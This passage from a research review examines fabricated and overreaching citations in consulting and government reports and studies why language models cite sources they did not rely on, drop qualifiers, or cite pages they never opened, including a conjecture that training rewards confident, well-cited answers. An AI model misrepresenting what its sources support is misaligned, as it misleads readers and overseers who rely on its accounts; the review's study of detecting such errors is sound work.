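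Two other statistics come from real sources. On page 11, the authors cite an index from Forter, a fraud-prevention company, for an 89 percent rise in loyalty fraud between 2018 and 2019, and GPTZero found that the index partly confirms this. On page 6, however, they give the same figure as the rise *since* 2019. This is citation overreach, because the index figure does not cover that later period.

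The authors also state twice that 72 percent of loyalty schemes have reported theft or fraud. They credit this to a payment company's post on one page and to a Forter summary on another. Both sources support the claim, but they are second-hand and the data are old. GPTZero traced the figure to what seems to be the original, a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos.

### How an invented source spreads

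GPTZero found that six months before EY cited the nonexistent "McKinsey & Company: Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", the trade magazine Financial IT had published a blog post with the same reference. EY's wording on page 10 is nearly identical to the post's claim that more than $200 billion in points "sit idle each year". In EY's table, the link for the report leads only to McKinsey's home page.

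EY, or a model it used, probably took the reference from the post or another text that contained it. Nobody has shown how the reference got into the post. A person copying from the post would have produced the same entry in EY's table, so the invented reference doesn't prove that a model wrote that part of the report.

The material then reached a wider audience because it had EY's name on it. The Canberra Times referred to the report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three used EY's report in their answers. These examples show that the report spread, but not that the McKinsey reference in particular did.

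This kind of error can survive a careful citation check. Suppose a model writes that unredeemed points are worth $200 billion and cites page 10 of EY's report. The report exists, the page number is right, and the page supports the claim, so the answer would pass the "according to" test in section 1. To find the error, a checker has to follow EY's reference to McKinsey and see that nothing is there.

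### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment in April 2026. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the same month after journalists reported that its reference list contained fictitious sources. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that at least six of the 67 academic citations were fictitious.

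According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the minister, Malatsi, said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. This was an inference, not the result of an investigation. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that Malatsi admitted the department had missed the fabricated references before publication.

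Six is a minimum, and it covers only sources that don't exist. The news reports don't say whether anyone checked the other 61 against the statements that cite them, or which proposals, if any, depended on the invented sources. Some of the policy may have had good support elsewhere, but Malatsi said the failure had compromised the credibility of the whole draft.

### Deloitte, KPMG and the US health department

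*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes false citations in Deloitte's 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Some of the cited papers did not exist, and some real researchers were credited with work they had not done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, was listed on an invented paper with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte said it had used AI "selectively" for a small number of citations, and that correcting them did not affect its findings.

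Paoli also describes a Deloitte report on welfare for the Australian government that cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, and it refunded part of its fee. Hale (June 2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication from another large consulting firm was also full of AI hallucinations.

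The US health department has had two cases. The first was a 2025 assessment of children's health that cited studies that do not exist and misattributed others. According to Tech Policy Press, the Washington Post found that dozens of the assessment's footnotes contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The marker is good evidence that someone used the software to find or format references, but it doesn't show who wrote the surrounding text. In Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations a Red Flag for Experts*, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said that the assessment resembled earlier AI cases but that nobody could know definitively whether it was one.

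The second case went to court. In June 2026, the department began to require groups that receive its teenage pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes what a lawyer for the groups challenging the rule found when she checked the seven supporting references:

- Two articles did not exist.
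- Three had real authors but named journals that had never published them. The authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, and those articles did not support the department's claims.
- The challengers raised no objection to the other two.

The department cited one of the real articles, about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, for a claim about how adolescents make decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that such citations are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", and on 19 August he granted part of the request to block the changes. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* gives the same counts. The ruling is preliminary, and the judge said only that the studies "appear" not to exist or not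 to support the claims.

### Sorting the errors

The cases with enough detail to classify break down as follows, using the five kinds of failure from section 1:

| Case | Error | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Links that do not lead to the cited source | Misnumbering if the source exists elsewhere, otherwise fabrication |
| EY Canada | Gartner and McKinsey reports that do not exist | Fabricated citation |
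| EY Canada | One year's 89 percent rise presented as the rise since that year | Citation overreach |
| South Africa | At least six invented references | Fabricated citation |
| Deloitte, Canada | Invented papers, some under real researchers' names | Fabricated citation |
| Deloitte, Australia | Invented papers | Fabricated citation |
| Deloitte, Australia | Invented quotation from a court judgment | Misattribution |
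| US health department, 2025 | Studies that do not exist | Fabricated citation |
| US health department, 2025 | Other studies misattributed | Misattribution |
| US health department, 2026 | Two articles that do not exist | Fabricated citation |
| US health department, 2026 | Three articles with the wrong journal and a claim they do not support | Misnumbering and misattribution |

Every case includes sources that do not exist or that nobody can find at the given address. Overreach appears once, in a report that had already attracted attention for its invented sources. None of the cases shows the fifth failure, treating a mapped control as proof that the control works.

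Some of the coverage also overstates the errors. Crosscheck writes that five of the health department's seven footnotes "were not real", but its own list shows two invented articles and three real ones cited with the wrong details and for the wrong claims. The distinction matters for preventing such errors because a library catalogue search would expose the two invented articles, but somebody had to read the other three to learn that they did not support the policy.

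### Why missing sources come to light first

Checking whether a source exists takes much less time than checking what it supports. A program can test all 492 of ENISA's links in minutes. A person who spent only five minutes reading each source and comparing it with the report would need 41 hours. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined ENISA's reports, told Der Spiegel that "all it would have taken was one click". One click is enough to find a dead link, but it would not have settled whether the wine-tasting note was sound.

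A cautious investigator will publish the clearest citation errors and leave out the debatable ones. If a report cites a study that does not exist, the publisher can only correct or withdraw the report. But when the error is dropping the words "if practicable" from an ISO clause, the report's authors can reply that they were summarising, and an editor may not think the dispute worth a story. GPTZero says it defines hallucinated citations narrowly because a false accusation would harm both the company and the authors.

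The lawsuit over the pregnancy grants is a partial exception. The challengers wanted to show that the department lacked evidence for its new rule, so they had a strong reason to find the real articles and compare them with the claims. Few readers of a threat report or policy brief have as strong a reason to check its sources.

Seo and colleagues' results for web answers (see section 2) suggest that many errors in published reports may go unnoticed. If even a modest share of the references with working links has similar problems, checking for dead links would miss most of the errors.

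### What the counts leave out

The error rates for ENISA (5 percent), South Africa (9 percent), EY (at least 59 percent) and the pregnancy grants (71 percent) are not comparable because they measure different things. ENISA's figure counts wrong footnotes, South Africa's counts invented academic sources, and the pregnancy grants figure includes real articles that did not support the claims. People also examined or publicised these documents because something looked wrong, so even a consistent count would not show the error rate in ordinary reports.

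A list of cases can't show how common citation errors are in published reports without the number of documents checked. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, lists five occasions on which AI errors embarrassed governments. GPTZero runs an automated search of public reports from major consulting firms, which could in principle produce an error rate. It calls the problem "endemic", but in its article on EY it doesn't say how many reports it scanned or how many were clean, and it has chosen to release its findings one report at a time.

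The evidence that AI caused the errors also varies. ENISA and Deloitte admitted using it. The marker in the 2025 health report points strongly to OpenAI's software, but the evidence for the 2026 grant notices is the pattern of errors. For EY, GPTZero also judged that the text reads as AI-generated. People invent and garble references too, and a tired researcher could easily get a journal name wrong.

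All of these documents were public, whereas companies usually share their control mappings only with their auditors. None of the errors described here is a wrong control number or a mistaken row in a crosswalk. ENISA's report has long appendices of attack techniques and vulnerability numbers, but the published accounts of its errors discuss only the footnotes.

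## Why do models claim more than their sources say?

Several causes probably work together. Experiments show that models sometimes answer from memory and then attach a citation, that their summaries leave out limits stated in their sources, and that they cite pages they have barely read. There is much less direct evidence for the popular idea that training rewards confident, well-cited answers. None of these experiments focused on security frameworks or laws.

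### Citing a source for something the model already knew

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a search returns a page with the answer, Berlin. A model that takes the answer from the page and a model that remembers it from training may write the same sentence with the same citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls both citations "correct" because the page supports the sentence, but calls only the first model's citation "faithful". "Relied-on" is a clearer term, since many other writers use "faithful" to mean that a claim matches its source.

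A model can write a claim from memory and then cite a source it did not rely on. This is overreach only if the claim goes beyond what the source supports. For example, a model may have learned from paraphrases that ISO/IEC 27001 requires measurable objectives. If it writes that and cites clause 6.2, it leaves out the clause's qualifier, "if practicable", because the paraphrases did not include it.

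Wallat and colleagues looked for this habit in Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with citations in its first answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the questions again. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12 percent of the time if the document was random and 57 percent of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

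The paper's abstract describes "up to 57% of the citations" as unfaithful, but the 57 percent is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not a share of ordinary citations. A relevant page about penguins with a planted mention of the emperor penguin is a poor source, but citing it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

In a cleaner test, reported in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They changed the number everywhere in those passages and asked again. Repeating the old number would show that a model had answered from memory instead of from the passages. Six open-weight models did this in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of clear cases. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of these remembered answers, about as often as to their other answers,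 although the passages no longer contained the number.

The edited passages resemble a new edition of a standard, where the text has changed but the model remembers the old version. The size of the change matters, though:

| Change to the date | Answers from memory, Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Answers from memory, Qwen2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

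A model may ignore a passage that dates an event 150 years too early because the date is implausible, which isn't a fault. The top row is therefore the best guide to how models treat ordinary documents. In 220 cases, the 7B model could have given the original number without any passages, but it still followed the edited text in 191 of them. So memory overrides the source in a minority of answers, at least for numbers and in these small models. Abbas and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because part of the study needed internal probabilities that the companies don't expose.

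A model can also draw just part of a sentence from memory. *CiteEval* (2025) gives an example in which a cited sentence contrasts a network hub, which repeats everything it receives, with a switch, which directs traffic. The source covers only the hub, so the citation supports half the sentence, even though it is the best one available.

### How a model decides to add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the step that produces the citation mark. They asked the model each simple question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts switched the citation on or off.

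In one example, the model receives a question about the capital of Uganda and the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". Early in its processing, the model marks "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurs in the document. Copying that mark alone was enough to restore or break the citation. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing also made it add more than 90 percent of its missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers.

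If larger models work this way, they could cite a passage that merely names PM-01 for a statement about PM-01 that the passage doesn't contain. The experiment doesn't establish this. The relevant documents named the right country or person and also contained the answer, while the distractors were random facts, so the main test can't fully separate matching a name from recognising support. Van Dort and Heuss also did not map how the model produces its answers, so they could not check how much that process overlaps with the decision to cite. They write that their results suggest the decision "may be driven by a sophisticated heuristic". Al Kalbani and colleagues, in a paper about how well AI tools review literature, make the stronger claim that Van Dort and Heuss "found" the decision to be separable from whether the passage is the source of the statement.

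There is some evidence that models keep track of where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues asked four open-weight models a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from a supplied document or from the model's own knowledge. Swapping the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. When they replaced the stored internal state from the question and answer with the state from another run, that reply matched the other run every time. The internal state therefore keeps some trace of the source, which a better citation method might use. But the trace may record only that a relevant document was present, which is also all the mark on "Uganda" seems to record. The study kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected reply about the source, so its results don't show how often such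 replies are accurate.

### Summaries that drop the limits

A model can rely entirely on its source and still overstate it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They labelled a conclusion as general if it did any of three things:

- It described a whole category instead of a specific or counted group, as in "parental warmth is protective".
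- It put a study's result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' 100 summaries did, both with a plain request and with a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
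| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made overclaiming worse for every model in the table that received both prompts, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Setting the models' temperature (the randomness of their word choice) to zero cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76 percent.

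One of the clearest cases concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract reported that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. It dropped the doses, the period and the comparison, and added a claim of safety that the quoted conclusion does not make.

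Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, but GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. Peters and Chin-Yee describe these models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain a general conclusion. That wording is too strong, because the figure behind it, 4.85, is a ratio of odds. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had a general conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 percent of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The comparison is also weak evidence of how models compare with press officers or journalists, who may exaggerate more than experts writing for other experts.

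The overall rates also depend heavily on verb tense. In all eight combinations of older models and prompts that Peters and Chin-Yee break down, the number of summaries with a new general conclusion equals the number that moved a result from the past to the present tense. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" broadens a claim, but few readers would object. A more useful count is how often the older models turned a finding about a specific group into a statement about a whole category. With a plain request, this happened in 13 of 200 summaries for Claude 2 and 53 of 200 for Llama 2.

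### Unread pages and combined findings

All these models date from early 2025 or before. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models, though it studies research reports, which draw on many sources at once. It took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched all the documents the report cited for supporting evidence, and another searched them for exceptions and contrary findings. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion for overstatement, from 1 (none) to 5.

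On one set of questions about AI research, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions, 51 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 percent of Gemini Deep Research's scored 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. These rates may be too high, because a person who rescored a sample without knowing which system had written each claim agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The test is also stricter than checking a citation, because a claim can match the page it cites and still be penalized for ignoring another page in the same report.

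The most likely reason for some of the overstatement is that the models didn't open most of the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent and relied on search extracts for the rest, typically about 600 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Such a short extract will often leave out a condition that appears in the middle of a long document.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full text of the documents that their first reports had cited. They also tried adding instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

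| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

This is the best evidence for any of the proposed causes in current models, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. Giving the model the full text helped, and instructions helped much more when it had that text. The result also suggests that prompting for accuracy does not always backfire, though the prompts, models and measures differ between studies. The full-text condition also switched off web search, so some of the improvement may come from the model not having to search. Even with both the full text and the instructions, a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions overstated the evidence.

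Models also overclaim when they combine findings from separate sources. One report described three ways to make an AI model cheaper to run and concluded that using them together "ensures" that a very large model stays fast. The sources supported each method in particular settings, but none had tested them together. A security report could make the same mistake by citing one study on multi-factor authentication and another on log review, then claiming that the two measures together stop account theft.

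Systems that cited more documents overstated more (a correlation of 0.37), but within any one system, reports that cited more documents were hardly worse (0.03). The difference between systems may therefore come from something else about the heavily citing ones, rather than from the "information overload" that Onweller and colleagues proposed for their search-depth results (see section 2).

Seo and colleagues suspect that the search engine behind each product causes models to distort their sources. In their data on web answers, the provider accounted for 88 percent of the variation between models in the rate of distorted citations, and a provider's larger model was usually little better than its smaller one. But a provider also chooses how to train its models, and the method of extracting citations varied by provider (see section 2), so the search engine may not be the cause. How a model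 uses its search results evidently matters too, since of two Perplexity models that share a search engine, the one that reasons step by step had a failure rate of 18 percent and the other 34 percent.

### Rewards for looking complete

After a model's initial training, developers adjust it using ratings that people or other models give its answers. If raters prefer answers that are confident, thorough and full of citations, training will encourage such answers whether or not the sources support them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a possible reason that models overgeneralise.

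The paper's own evidence that this training causes overgeneralisation is thin. ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a "research preview", overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, and the paper suggests that unfinished models have had less time to develop the tendency. But a release label doesn't show how much of this training a model has had, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a finished product, overgeneralised even less.

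Parts of the argument have some support. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which users found answers with more citations more credible, whether or not the citations supported the claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified general ones, higher than either laypeople or experts did. Developers who use such models as graders might therefore accidentally reward broad claims during training, though this is conjecture because the study did not examine training.

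In one study, however, the grader gave little credit for length. Singha Roy and colleagues had two models revise their reports and used GPT-5 to grade the revisions against the benchmark's checklists. Revising without new material made the reports 50 to 60 percent longer but raised their scores by about one point or less. Giving the models the cited documents raised the scores by 4 and 10 points. A person rating answers without a checklist might give more credit for length.

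None of these studies trained the same model with different rewards and compared how much it overstated its sources. Section 8 covers experiments that change the training.

### How compliance wording invites overreach

The question itself can push a model towards a stronger answer. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising and why, since the model has to choose one and justify it. Compliance questions often have the same form. For example, someone who asks "Which of our controls satisfies clause 6.2?" is assuming that one of them does.

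The vocabulary makes it worse, because a small change of wording can turn a modest statement into a legal or technical commitment. These are invented examples:

| Source | Overreaching version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| This control addresses account management. | This control satisfies the account management requirement. | Relevance became full compliance |
| Organisations should review their logs weekly. | Organisations shall review their logs weekly. | A recommendation became a requirement |
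| The company has a policy on laptop encryption. | The company's laptops are encrypted. | A document became a working safeguard |
| Of 300 customers we surveyed, 60 percent reported phishing. | Sixty percent of companies suffer phishing attacks. | One vendor's customers became an industry |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so swapping them changes the meaning, even though an editor could accept the swap in most other writing. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 make this mistake especially easy because they describe the same controls, the first with "shall" and the second with "should". A model could take its wording from one and cite the other.

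The studies above did not count these particular shifts, but the change from a survey to an industry resembles one that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, from a specific group to a whole category. The closest evidence on the change from a policy to a protection is Voicu's small test with similarly worded controls, in which a model often confused assessing a threat with resisting it (see section 4).

The evidence on recommendations is more reassuring, because the older models showed no general tendency to add them. Across the same eight combinations of older models and prompts, the summaries added a recommendation that was not in the abstract 40 times and removed one 58 times. Turning a recommendation into a requirement is a different error. It could be tested fairly easily by giving a model guidance that uses only "should", asking for a summary, and counting how often "shall" or "must" appears.

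## Can people and programs tell support from overreach?

Most overreach is harder to detect than a swap of "shall" for "should", because someone has to compare the whole claim with the passage and decide whether the difference matters. People usually agree on whether a source fully supports a claim, but much less on why it doesn't. Programs now find nearly all references to sources that do not exist. They miss more errors about what a source says, and they raise many false alarms. The evidence comes from law, medicine, science and general web text, not from control mappings.

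### One claim, three verdicts

Suppose a policy brief says that ISO/IEC 27001 requires all information security objectives to be measurable, and cites clause 6.2. The clause says "measurable (if practicable)". A checker's verdict depends on the labels available:

| Available labels | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, not supported | Not supported | The clause does not establish the whole claim |
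| Supported, contradicted, insufficient | Contradicted | The clause allows exceptions, which the word "all" rules out |
| Full, partial, none | Partial | The clause requires measurable objectives, but only where practicable |

Other verdicts are defensible. A rater who reads the sentence as a rough summary might call it "supported", and one who hesitates to call it "contradicted" might choose "insufficient".

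All three schemes appear in the datasets that Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined in *AttributionBench*, a test for programs that check citations. To compare the programs, they converted all the labels to two. Such conversions affect the results because partial support has to be given one of the two labels. *SimInter* (2026), a study of software that simulates users of recommendation systems, counts partial support as support, while citation recall, the measure from section 2, counts it as failure. A verdict of "partial" on the ISO claim would therefore raise one score and lower the other.

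*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) uses a two-label scheme for legal research. A citation is "on point" only if the cited authority supports the legal proposition in the text, and covering the same topic is not enough.

### Recording what a source does not prove

A *support label* records more than a verdict. It says whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, and then states what the source establishes and what it leaves unproved. The label for the ISO claim could read:

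- *Verdict:* partial support.
- *The source supports:* security objectives must be measurable where practicable.
- *The source does not prove:* that every objective must be measurable, or that any particular organisation has measurable objectives.

The second line gives an editor a sentence that could replace the claim. The third covers both the overreach in the brief and the mistake a reader might later make of treating a requirement in a standard as evidence about a company.

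A labeling scheme also needs a label for citations that nobody has checked. Soldani (2026) uses one in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent. An appendix maps the handbook's recommended controls to 17 outside frameworks, and 13 of its 14 rows cite controls from Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. Soldani marks all these control numbers "UNVERIFIED" because the standard is behind a paywall and only secondary summaries were available. The numbers may still be correct. For instance, the handbook's A.8.24 for cryptography and A.8.25 for secure development match the ones in the Chalmers thesis (see section 4).

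The appendix also warns that "a control being present is not evidence that it is effective". In one row, it states that isolating the agent from the rest of a computer "complements, does not implement" application control, one of the Australian government's eight basic security measures. Most rows have no such note, so readers know that the mapping is open to interpretation but can't tell what each row leaves unproved.

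Soldani's own reviews show what a partial check can miss. In August 2026, a review of the crosswalk found wrong clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, in seven rows. The row on human oversight under the EU AI Act also left out the ability to disregard or override the system's output, one of five abilities listed in Article 14. The same review confirmed the identifier of a 2016 engineering standard but missed that a 2024 edition had replaced it. Soldani caught that in a second review in November, which covered the identity and edition of every source but not whether the mappings to them were right.

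### How well people agree

Agreement depends on what raters have to decide. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports how two people labelled clinical claims paired with word-for-word quotations. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) does the same for scientific claims and candidate evidence. The last column gives Cohen's kappa (see section 4):

| Study | Decision | Pairs | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
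|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Full, partial or no support | 70 | 91.4 | 0.85 |
| *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* | One of five verdicts | 250 | 94.4 | 0.73 |
| *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* | Why the evidence is insufficient | 215 | 54.9 | 0.36 |

The last row matters most for support labels. It covers only the pairs that both raters had judged insufficient, and the raters gave the same reason for barely more than half of them. A label that states what a source leaves unproved requires this kind of judgement, so experts may agree on the verdict and still fill in the third line differently.

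Raters can also disagree about whether a source supports a claim fully or only partially. In *SimInter*, three raters placed 105 claims in four categories, and the strictest rater called only 24.8 percent of them "supported", far fewer than the other two did. The headline support rate is 94 percent because it counts partial support and pools all three raters, so it would be misleading to read it as a rate of full support.

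After the researchers merged full and partial support, all three raters agreed on 85.7 percent of the claims. That is only slightly more than the 83 percent or so they would have agreed on by chance if each had marked a random 94 percent of the claims as supported.

### Where raters split

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 14 public datasets used to test fact-checking programs. They first removed statements that were unclear on their own, about 42 percent of the original examples. Four language models then checked the remaining 1,749. When a model disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers reviewed the example.

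The reviewers examined 344 examples this way. They judged the model right in 117 and the original label right in 68, and found no clear answer in the other 159. They could see the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them. They initially agreed with each other on only 52.4 percent of the examples, but these were chosen to be hard, so that figure does not describe ordinary citations.

The team sorted the 159 unclear examples by the main cause of doubt. The security examples in this table are invented:

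| Cause | Share (%) | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| The source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7 | The source blames "the group", and the claim names APT28 |
| The wording is vague or has two meanings | 29.6 | The source asks for "appropriate" encryption, and the claim says "strong" |
| The reader needs outside knowledge | 20.1 | The source says Midnight Blizzard, and the claim says APT29 |
| The numbers differ slightly | 10.1 | The source counts 4,875 incidents, and the claim says 4,900 |
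| Other | 2.5 | |

Outside knowledge is probably a bigger problem in security than these figures suggest, because the field uses many alternative names and abbreviations. A threat analyst would accept the citation about Midnight Blizzard, but a general reader following the same instructions would reject it.

### Language models as judges

Early results for automatic checkers were encouraging but hard to trust. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 correctly judged about 85 percent of a set of citations from Microsoft's New Bing. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the checker was judging output from the same kind of model.

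*AttributionBench* provided a broader test a year later. Even after extra training on the task, GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 score of only about 80 percent. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, and random guessing would score about 50 percent. On questions written by specialists in various fields, the best model tested reached only 62 percent.

Li, Yue and colleagues also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66 percent, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man became a traitor to his party, although the source said only that he seemed to have fallen out of favour with the regime. Another 26.8 percent arose because the human raters had seen the whole web page while the model had only an extract. Telling the model to be stricter barely improved its overall accuracy, because it accepted fewer unsupported claims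 but rejected more supported ones.

These models are now old, and a newer judge did much better on a narrower task. *Verifiable by Construction* compared a DeepSeek model with the two people who labelled the 70 clinical pairs. The model's ratings differed from one person's on six pairs and from the other's on eight, and were lower every time. Both people confirmed all 30 pairs that the model had rated fully supported, though with so small a sample the true confirmation rate could be as low as 88 percent.

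Short quotations make support easier to judge because the judge sees all the relevant text. The judge in Singha Roy and colleagues' study had to check each conclusion against many documents at once and was much less reliable (see section 6).

Too little text can make a judge reject good citations. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o scientific claims with the references that human authors had chosen for them. GPT-4o accepted only 16 to 17 percent of the correct references when it saw just the abstracts, and 36 to 38 percent when it saw the full papers. It did not accept any wrong ones. Someone checking a control mapping against only the controls' titles or short summaries could expect a similar problem.

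CiteGuard takes a passage with one citation removed and searches for the missing paper. Its best version found the original in 68.1 percent of cases, compared with 69.2 percent for people. This score doesn't measure how well it detects overreach, since the original paper may not support everything in the passage, and a different paper may be just as good. When expert raters judged whether CiteGuard's alternative suggestions were at least as strong as the originals, they agreed with each other 72.7 percent of the time.

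### When bad labels change the ranking

Errors in an answer key can distort how checkers rank. Seo, Han and colleagues corrected the mislabelled examples they had found, removed the ambiguous ones, and compared the rankings of nine checkers before and after. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first.

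The cleaning method may have favoured large general models. The team reviewed an example only if at least one of four such models disagreed with its label, so it never looked for wrong labels that all four agreed with. The team excluded those four from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may judge examples similarly.

On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored only 9.4, far below random guessing, probably because of the same selection. Each of these examples was included because a similar model had disagreed with its label, so o1 was likely to disagree too. Seo, Han and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different rules for unclear cases, but the selection is a simpler explanation.

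Nearly every model improved when its instructions included nine worked examples, and o1's score rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on the cleaned data. Part of the task is evidently learning what the raters counted as "supported", which a definition does not fully convey.

### Detection by type of error

The best breakdown by type of error comes from law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US appeals courts before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. It added 300 statements generated by older language models about what a court had decided, most of which were wrong. Several models then searched the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and flagged suspected errors.

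The table shows the percentage of each type of error that three of the systems found in the test portion. The last row gives the percentage of all their flags that matched a real error:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| The case name and reference do not match | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Wrong page number | 53 | 4 | 19 |
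| Altered quotation | 95 | 72 | 79 |
| Misrepresented content | 83 | 66 | 60 |
| All errors | 84 | 63 | 67 |
| Flags that were correct | 41 | 76 | 17 |

Fabricated citations and mismatched names were the easiest to find. Altered quotations were the next easiest for GPT-5, which often searched within the opinions it had retrieved. Misrepresented content was harder to find for all three models.

That category includes overreach, but it is broader. One planted error changed a statement about "these rules" into one about "any private policies", an overstatement that a compliance writer might make. But more than half the examples in the category came from older models' statements about court decisions, and many of those statements may be entirely wrong. The 83 percent for GPT-5 is therefore not a detection rate for dropped qualifiers, which are probably harder to catch.

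Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, largely because the systems couldn't access the sources they needed. The official page numbers of many cases are available only in commercial databases, and about a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Paywalled standards create the same difficulty, since even a capable model can't confirm that clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 contains a particular phrase if it can't open the standard.

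GPT-5 was also limited to 30 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues reviewed the errors it missed in three of the categories and found that it had run out of steps in 37 percent of cases. It wasted many steps repeating searches that had already failed.

### False alarms

A checker that flags too much can waste reviewers' time and damage the reputation of honest writers. Six in ten of GPT-5's flags in the legal test did not match a real error. The share of false flags would probably be higher for briefs written carefully by people, since the test excerpts contained so many errors.

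Some false alarms occurred because programs treated a case's absence from a database as proof that the case did not exist. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent. GPT-5 did better than Gemini partly because it searched elsewhere, for example in other opinions that cited the same case. When it found nothing conclusive, it sometimes left the verdict open.

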